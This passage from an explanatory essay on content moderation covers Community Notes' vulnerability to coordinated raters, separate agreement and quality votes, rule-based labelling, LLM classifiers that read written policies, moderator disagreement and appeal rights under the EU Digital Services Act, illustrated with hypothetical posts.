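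The five per cent that matters is a share of those who rate a particular note, which can be far fewer people than five per cent of X's million or so raters. Andreou and Sirivianos found that ratings are also concentrated, with the most active 1% of raters supplying 23.1% of them. *Hyperactive Minority Alter the Stability of Community Notes* (Nudo, Nemmi and colleagues, 2026) links this kind of imbalance to unstable outcomes. As with organised reporting, a campaign can do a lot with a few busy accounts if its targets have few defenders.

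The simulations probably overstate the danger on X itself, because they leave out several safeguards that Selvam and colleagues describe:

- X looks for accounts that rate the same notes in suspiciously similar ways, and can discard their ratings.
- It recalculates scores without the most active 0.1% of raters.
- A note needs at least four helpful ratings from each side.
- X asks a random sample of contributors to rate notes, and holds a note back if their ratings give it a very different score.

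Selvam and colleagues were mainly concerned with the opposite abuse, in which a group fakes agreement to get a bad note published. In the core model alone, fewer than ten coordinated ratings could have pushed up to 10.7% of below-median notes over the threshold. X added the random-sample check in response.

Most of these safeguards can only stop a note from appearing. That makes sense against fake agreement, but it doesn't help a good note that a hostile group has voted down. Of the measures listed, only discarding suspicious ratings could bring such a note back. Truong and colleagues suggest watching for a sudden fall in the publication of one kind of note, and checking for raters who persistently undervalue notes that X has published. The first idea depends on classifying the notes correctly, which the software does poorly when it is under attack.

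### Notes that never appear

Most notes are not published. Laprevotte counts 857,256 notes written between November 2025 and August 2026, of which X published 91,670, or 10.7%. That is slightly higher than the 8.3% that Truong and colleagues cite for the four years to January 2025, when the average delay was 26 hours. They also cite a rate of about 6% for Meta's version in its first months.

In January 2025, according to Selvam and colleagues, 88.1% of all notes on X were still waiting for more ratings and only 4.0% had the status "not helpful". A correction loses most of its effect if it is delayed by two days. Alimohammadi and colleagues cite research in which posts got about 50% fewer reposts if a note appeared within 12 hours, but less than 10% fewer if it took about 48 hours.

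The share of notes that X publishes varies widely by topic. In Andreou and Sirivianos's data, it was 27.2% for scams and fraud, 6.7% for immigration and 6.3% for Israel and Gaza. Note writers contribute to the problem, since 71.2% of notes lean towards the writer's own side. But a rule that requires agreement will also publish the smallest share of notes on the topics people disagree about most, however good the notes are.

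This matters most in elections. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti (2026), in *Community Notes undermoderate polarizing content by design creating risks in electoral processes*, analysed 1.9 million notes, 135 million ratings and independent measures of ideology in 13 countries. Although X's axis matches left–right politics, as noted in the previous section, the system under-moderated polarising content around recent elections. This is a more serious criticism than saying the code is faulty, because better estimates of who is on which side wouldn't fix the problem.

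De la Fuente, Doctor and Hohlfeld (2025), in *Community Notes Public Comments to the Oversight Board*, found from a year of X's data that people across the political spectrum trust the notes, but that the features behind this trust also limit what the system can do about harmful or polarising posts. If a false rumour about a minority spreads during an election, a correction may therefore have to wait until some of the people spreading the rumour agree with it.

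### Publishing by precedent

Some notes go unshown because the formula penalises notes with few ratings. Laprevotte estimates this penalty at about nine extra ratings, while Andreou and Sirivianos put it much lower. Selvam and colleagues' account of X's scaling supports Laprevotte's estimate. Laprevotte looked at 529,847 notes that were waiting for ratings and had passed every test in the core model except the helpfulness score. A third of them had good enough ratings and just needed more of the same. Many will never get them, since 44.3% of the older notes in this group received no further ratings from established raters after their first day.

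Laprevotte's proposal, published in November 2026, is to compare a new note with notes that X has already accepted. The rule measures eight things, four for each side of the axis: the strength of support, the strength of opposition, the number of raters and the number of raters far from the centre. It publishes a note if

- its evidence is at least as good on all eight measures as that of five or more published notes
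- no rejected note has evidence at least as good as its own on all eight
- its total support passes a minimum, equal to about eight typical ratings
- all this would still hold after one more strongly negative rating.

The comparison uses only the ratings, so a note about football can serve as a precedent for a note about vaccines. It also removes a quirk of X's formula that lets a mildly supportive rating lower a note's score.

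Laprevotte replayed the ratings from November 2025 to August 2026 and found that the rule would have published 105,019 notes. X had also published 69,074 of these, and the rule would have published them a median of 0.9 hours earlier. Laprevotte suggests adding the other 35,945 to the notes X chose, which would increase the number published by 39%.

Contributors X had picked at random found the new notes helpful 85.8% of the time, about the same as for notes that only X published (86.5%) but below the figure for X's publications overall (90.8%). About a third of the notes that the rule published early would have failed on later evidence. If X waited until a note's status became final, 22,351 additions would remain, with a helpful share of 91.0%, but the gain in speed would be lost.

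In Laprevotte's tests, the rule also reduced the share of targeted notes that one established account could suppress, from 24.4% under X's approach to 5.6%. But it increased the share that five accounts working together could get published, from 4.0% to 17.7%. This trade-off may help a minority that struggles to get accurate notes past a few determined opponents, but it hurts that minority if the notes are false claims about it.

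Precedent wouldn't help much with the missing axis. It uses the same two sides as X, so a note that divides both of them over trust in institutions would still face heavy opposition from each. It might do more for small languages, where notes have few ratings and some of those ratings are good. But Andreou and Sirivianos warn against accepting less evidence in those communities, so X would need to test the rule there separately before relying on it.

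## Separate questions, written rules and appeals

Bridging, weighting and precedent all use ratings people have already given. A platform can also change what it asks people, or have somebody check a post against a written rule before storing a label.

### Two votes instead of one

A downvote can mean several things, so LessWrong, a forum about reasoning and AI, lets readers vote separately on a comment's overall quality and on whether they agree with it. The site uses only the quality score to rank comments and calculate authors' reputations, so readers can disagree with a comment without pushing it down the page.

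The Effective Altruism Forum has a similar system. Its two scores tend to rise and fall together, though a few comments have combined strong agreement with heavy downvotes. Readers may be overrating comments they agree with, which the second vote is meant to prevent. But true comments may deserve both agreement and praise, and comments in busy threads get more votes of both kinds. The totals aren't enough to tell these explanations apart. A forum could learn more by asking people who reject a comment's conclusion to rate the comment's quality.

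Suppose the example community adopts separate votes on agreement and quality, and three quarters of the 840 people who dislike the peaceful opinion (post B) click only "disagree". The other 210 call it a bad contribution. If all 360 people who object to the coded threat (post A) call that a bad contribution, the threat now has the worse score. This result depends on voters' restraint, because only the quality vote affects the ranking, and anyone who wants to hide post B therefore has a reason to use it.

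### Asking about features or about the rule

Two questions can produce different labels even when they seem equivalent. For *Judging facts, judging norms* (2023), Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues invented a dress code, a school meal policy, a building's rules on dogs and guidelines for online comments. Each code banned three features, such as high sugar content in a meal. Some crowd workers weren't shown the rule and said only which of the features an item had. If a worker ticked at least one, the researchers recorded a violation. Other workers read the rule and said whether the item broke it. Each code had 2,000 images or comments, and 20 workers from each group judged each item.

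The labels from workers who saw only the features yielded more violations. The average difference was less than 8 percentage points for clothing and comments, and 15 to 20 points for meals and dogs. Telling these workers the purpose, such as deciding whether clothes would suit an office, didn't remove the difference. The effect on speech may be modest, since only 3.5% of individual comments showed a statistically significant difference, compared with 37.8% of meals.

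Balagopalan and colleagues suggest that people give the benefit of the doubt when their answer could hurt somebody, whereas a wrong description seems harmless. They also trained models on both sets of labels and tested them against the judgments of people who had read the rule. The models trained on feature labels were less accurate and more often flagged violations where people found none. Adding 20% to 40% noise to the training labels reduced accuracy by a similar amount. The test favoured the other models, whose training labels came from the same question, but the comparison is reasonable because a moderation system is supposed to reproduce judgments about the rule.

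For many toxicity datasets, workers describe comments, and platforms then use those descriptions to decide whether the comments are allowed. Asking workers whether a comment breaks a written rule should lead platforms to restrict fewer acceptable comments. It could also lead them to miss more harmful ones, because workers may give a coded threat the benefit of the doubt.

### What a report form asks for

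People's loyalties affect which posts they report, so platforms could show them the rule when they report one. *Incorporating Procedural Fairness in Flag Submissions on Social Media Platforms* (Shim and Jhaver, 2024) describes an experiment in which 2,936 US participants reported posts through one of 54 mock forms. The forms differed in their list of categories, whether they displayed guidelines, whether they had a text box and what information they gave about the reviewer. Participants found the process more transparent when they could see guidelines, and felt they had more of a voice when they could write in a text box.

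These results measure how fair the process seemed, not whether the reports were accurate. A text box could please users without changing any decisions. A platform could test accuracy by randomly assigning users different forms and comparing how often independent reviewers uphold their reports.

Some participants wanted to highlight the part of a post that broke the rules. For post A, that would let a minority member point to the code and explain it to a reviewer who had never seen it.

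### Classifiers that read a policy

Software can also compare a post with a rule. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) describes two models that take a written policy and a piece of content, then produce a verdict with their reasoning. The models don't infer the rules from labelled examples, so a developer can change the rules by editing the policy instead of collecting new labels and retraining.

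The model therefore doesn't have to infer what a community forbids from what its members dislike. But somebody still has to write the policy, just as somebody has to write the principles that AI laboratories use to train chatbots. The model also has to learn to interpret the policy. OpenAI trained an internal version by rewarding it for matching human experts' judgments. If those experts had overlooked coded threats, the model could have learned to overlook them too.

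Tests of such models also use human judgments as the answer key. Thomas, Kelley and colleagues (2024), in *Supporting Human Raters with the Detection of Harmful Content*, reported that older Google models were about 90% accurate, measured against the verdicts of Google's own raters.

More recently, in *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?*, Majumdar, Paul and colleagues (2026) labelled 4,000 posts from the social network Bluesky according to its policy. In a random sample of 1,000 posts, the best model, Gemini 3.5, found 67% of the harmful ones, and 55% of its flags were correct. Bluesky's own system flagged nothing wrongly but found only 12% of the harmful posts. The sample contained only about 27 harmful posts, so these percentages are rough.

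Models that received only a short description of each label flagged far too many posts, and adding details such as exceptions roughly halved the number. Showing Gemini 3.5 past moderation decisions instead of the full policy worked about as well but cost nearly three times as much. Written rules are also easier for people to read and criticise than a collection of past decisions.

*SafePyramid* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026) set a harder test, asking models to list every rule broken in a conversation with a chatbot. The first level has about 16 independent rules per policy. The second has about 29, including exceptions and conditions, and the third has about 33, written in the terms of an invented framework. The table shows how often models got the list exactly right.

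| Model and method | Independent rules | Exceptions and conditions | Invented framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, whole policy at once | 54.0% | 35.3% | 12.9% |
| GPT-5.5, one rule at a time | 47.8% | 51.5% | 12.1% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b, whole policy at once | 38.6% | 2.0% | 0.2% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b, one rule at a time | 46.5% | 42.3% | 8.0% |

These scores understate how well the models judge individual rules. A model that judged each rule correctly 95% of the time, with independent errors, would get all 16 right only 44% of the time (0.95¹⁶) and all 29 right 23% of the time. But the policy's length alone can't explain a score of 2.0%. The smaller model did much better when the researchers gave it one rule at a time with the relevant context, so a platform can get better results from it by splitting up the policy. GPT-6 and later models may also do better than GPT-5.5.

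One common mistake was that models matched a keyword without accounting for who was speaking or whether the speaker rejected the idea. People who discuss abuse could lose posts this way, such as a member of the minority who quotes a threat to condemn it.

*Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety Moderator* (2026) reports more favourable results for a compact model. Without written reasoning, the model's F1 scores on custom policies ranged from 0.72 to 1.00 across nine subjects and scenarios. These scores aren't comparable with the earlier results, because a model can get a good F1 score without ever listing every broken rule. Finding one broken rule is enough to decide whether to remove a post, but citing the wrong rule gives the post's author the wrong thing to appeal against.

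A model can also reach the right verdict without using the policy. *LPG* (2026) tests for this by taking content that breaks a rule and deleting only that rule from the policy, so the correct verdict becomes "safe". Qwen3-4B, a small general-purpose model, changed its verdict in 64% of cases, or 82% when it reasoned first. DynaGuard-8B, a model built for applying custom policies, changed its verdict in only 36%. If a community repealed a ban on some unpopular opinion, a model like DynaGuard-8B might keep enforcing it. Developers can run the same test on their own policies before relying on a model.

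Cost is another obstacle. OpenAI's *Technical Report* (2025) acknowledges that its models can be slow and expensive to run on everything a platform publishes, and that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good labels can still be more accurate. *Iris Content Guard* (2026) therefore goes back to training the model on the policy, which makes each check cheaper. But the developer then has to retrain the model to change the policy, and critics can't edit a rule to see whether the verdict changes.

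### The same rule in different hands

Two models can reach different decisions under the same policy. Majumdar and colleagues compared Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.5, which usually agreed. When they didn't, Gemma often labelled a post rude, citing the definition of rudeness, while Qwen labelled it safe, citing the exceptions. Two of the researchers separately judged these disputes and agreed on which model had made the better decision in only 40% of them. If the policy leaves room for both answers, reading it more accurately can't settle the dispute.

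People have the same difficulty. Koshy, Bajpai and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring User-Moderator Alignment on r/ChangeMyView*, surveyed 798 users of a subreddit where people post an opinion and invite others to change their mind. For four of the five rules, more than 70% of users rated their support at four or five out of five. The researchers then showed the users comments reported for breaking those rules.

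The correlation between users' opinions and moderators' decisions ranged from .14 to .45, depending on the rule. Squaring these figures shows that the two shared only 2% to 20% of their variation. Users did only slightly better when asked to predict what moderators had done, and they underestimated how often moderators removed comments. So people can endorse a rule without agreeing with how moderators apply it, or even knowing how they do.

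The correlations would probably be higher across all comments, since the survey left out the many harmless ones that nobody reports. They also don't measure who applied the rules better. Even with these limits, a developer can't assume that labels made under a popular rule have the community's support.

Vague rules also leave room for bias. In *Perceptions of Censorship and Moderation Bias in Political Debate Forums* (2018), Shen, Yoder and colleagues studied a debate group on Ravelry, a website for knitters and other textile crafters. The group's rules included vague instructions such as "Behave civilly", and some of its conservative minority accused the moderators of tolerating behaviour in liberals that they punished in conservatives.

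Shen and colleagues analysed 350,376 posts. They used the group's "agree" and "disagree" tags to identify users with minority views, and controlled for kinds of language that often got posts moderated, such as dismissive exclamations. The odds that moderators would act on a post were 5.7 times as high for users with minority views, but the researchers called the effect negligible because its standardised size was only 0.13.

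Both descriptions can be accurate because moderation was rare. If moderators acted on 2 in every 1,000 majority posts, odds 5.7 times as high would mean they acted on about 11 in every 1,000 minority posts. Moderators would still leave most minority posts alone, but "negligible" seems to understate a difference of that size if bias caused it.

Moderator bias may explain only part of the disparity, or none of it. The controls for language were crude, so they could have missed real differences in behaviour. Moderators also judged only the posts that users flagged, and a minority has more opponents to flag its posts. Even an impartial moderator would then act on a larger share of the minority's violations, because more of the majority's would never be flagged. That fits the complaint that others got away with the same thing.

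Moderators also disagree with one another. *The Gray Area* (Alipour, Phadke and colleagues, 2026) studied 4.3 million decisions from 24 subreddits, mostly political or controversial, that publish their moderation logs. About 13.5% of the decisions belonged to disputed cases, in which at least two moderators, human or automated, took opposite actions. Trolling, harassment and organised invasions from other subreddits were more common in disputed cases than in undisputed ones, while spam and formatting errors were less common.

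Many disputes began with a bot applying a rule too literally. One filter for transgender issues, a banned topic, removed a comment because "entrenched" contains "tren". (The paper gives two figures for the share of disputes that involved bots, 46% and over 90%, which are hard to reconcile.) A person often restored comments removed this way, but minorities whose vocabulary is on a filter's list have to wait for someone to do so.

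Language models given the subreddit's description and rules still did poorly on cases that human moderators had disputed. The best of six models, Llama 70B, had an average F1 score of 0.61 on undisputed cases and about 0.51 on disputed ones. Guessing would score about 0.5 on this balanced test. Correct answers were defined by the last moderator's decision, so some of the models' errors may be agreement with a moderator who was overruled. The models were also well behind today's best. Still, when moderators have disagreed about a case, a stored label of "removed" partly reflects who acted last.

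### Discussion before the verdict

Moderators could discuss content with each other before deciding whether to remove it. Penn Today describes an experiment by Douglas Guilbeault and Damon Centola in which more than 600 politically diverse participants classified controversial social media content. Participants who worked in groups reached near-perfect agreement on what should stay online, compared with 38% agreement among those who worked alone. The Annenberg School for Communication's *Working in Groups Can Help Republicans and Democrats Agree on Controversial Content* describes the participants as content moderation workers and discloses that Facebook funded the study but had no part in its design.

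Agreement this high could come from insight or conformity. Guilbeault and Centola think interaction filters out individual quirks and leads separate groups to similar classifications. If members had just copied whoever spoke first, different groups should have ended up with different answers. Similar answers are therefore evidence against that kind of conformity, but they would also appear if dissenters in every group gave in to an opinion most people already held.

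Discussion clearly helps with post A, because someone who recognises the threat can explain it to the others. If the community draws twelve people at random, there is a 99.5% chance that at least one of them will recognise it (1 − 0.64¹²). Without discussion, only about 10% of such groups would vote to remove the post.

For post B, the average group of twelve has about ten people who object to the opinion and two who don't. The two may persuade the others that it breaks no rule, or they may get tired of arguing. Researchers could check whether people changed their minds or only went along with the group by recording their private opinions before and after the discussion. In some groups, one member would know a relevant fact, such as the meaning of a code, and in others, one member would only hold an unpopular view. If both kinds of dissenter usually gave way, the group's agreement would be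 a poor label.

### Appeals

The first verdict is sometimes wrong, however people reached it. Koshy and colleagues cite a survey of Reddit users who had recently had a post removed. Of these users, 73% hadn't expected the removal and about 60% considered it unfair. People judge their own posts leniently, so the share of removals that were mistakes is probably lower than 60%.

Appeals usually protect only the author. Shim and Jhaver point out that people who report a post have few or no ways to challenge a platform's decision. An appeal can therefore save post B, but it can't get post A removed if a reviewer has already cleared it.

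The EU's Digital Services Act gives users at least six months to complain, free of charge, if a platform removes their content or suspends their account. People who reported content as illegal can also complain if the platform leaves it up, but this right may not help someone who reported a post only for breaking the platform's own rules. Qualified staff must supervise decisions on complaints, and platforms can't rely on automation alone. If a complaint fails, the person who made it can go to a certified outside body, although its decision isn't binding. The smallest companies are generally exempt.

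The Act also requires a platform to warn anyone who frequently submits manifestly unfounded reports, and then to stop processing that person's reports for a reasonable period. The same applies to complaints. The platform must consider how many were unfounded, what share of the person's total they made up, how serious the abuse was and, where possible, what the person intended. A report or complaint is "manifestly" unfounded if a layperson could see the problem without detailed analysis.

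This is a sensible standard for most cases because it doesn't punish people for getting a difficult question wrong. Coded threats are an exception because they are designed to look harmless to a layperson. A member of a minority who reports several of them without explaining the code could look like a serial abuser of the reporting system. The provision also does little about 20 accounts that each file one false report against the same person, because no single account files false reports frequently.

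Thomas and colleagues recommend that a platform never send an appeal to the same model that made the decision. A different model trained on similar data could make the same mistake, so if the dispute is over a dialect, a person who knows that dialect would be a better reviewer.

Successful appeals are useful training data because they identify posts that looked like violations but weren't, the kind of example that Samory found missing from most moderation datasets. But they will always be incomplete. If a platform wrongly removes 100 posts, 20 of the posters appeal and 15 succeed, the other 85 posts stay in the archive as violations. To find them, the platform would have to recheck a random sample of its removals. Rechecking a sample of the posts it left up would help it find missed harm.

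### Posts A and B under a written rule

Suppose the community replaces votes on removals with a form. Anyone who wants a post removed has to identify the rule it breaks, the people it targets and the words that break the rule. The rules forbid threats against members but allow offensive opinions. A reviewer checks the claim, and the number of people making it doesn't affect the verdict.

The table includes post C, the peaceful opinion from a majority member.

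| | Disapproval in majority and minority | Target | Rule broken | Correct verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Post A, coded threat | 30% and 90% | minority members | no threats | remove |
| Post B, peaceful opinion | 90% and 30% | nobody | none | keep |
| Post C, peaceful opinion | 30% and 90% | nobody | none | keep |

The form can distinguish post A from post C, although their disapproval rates are identical. A single report can get post A removed if it explains the code and the reviewer accepts the explanation. Hundreds of people can still report post B, but they have no rule to cite unless they invent a threat, and the reviewer can check that claim against the text.

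The reviewer can get post A wrong, since most people in the majority don't recognise the code and some phrases that sound like codes are innocent. Earlier examples of the phrase and a second reviewer from the minority would help. If the reviewer still clears the post, the person who reported it needs a right of appeal, as does the author of post B if the reviewer believes a false report.

The rules themselves are a harder problem because, if the community votes on them, the majority has 900 of the 1,000 votes and could add a ban on insulting the community's values. Everyone who detests post B could then name a target and a rule, and a careful reviewer would have to remove the post.
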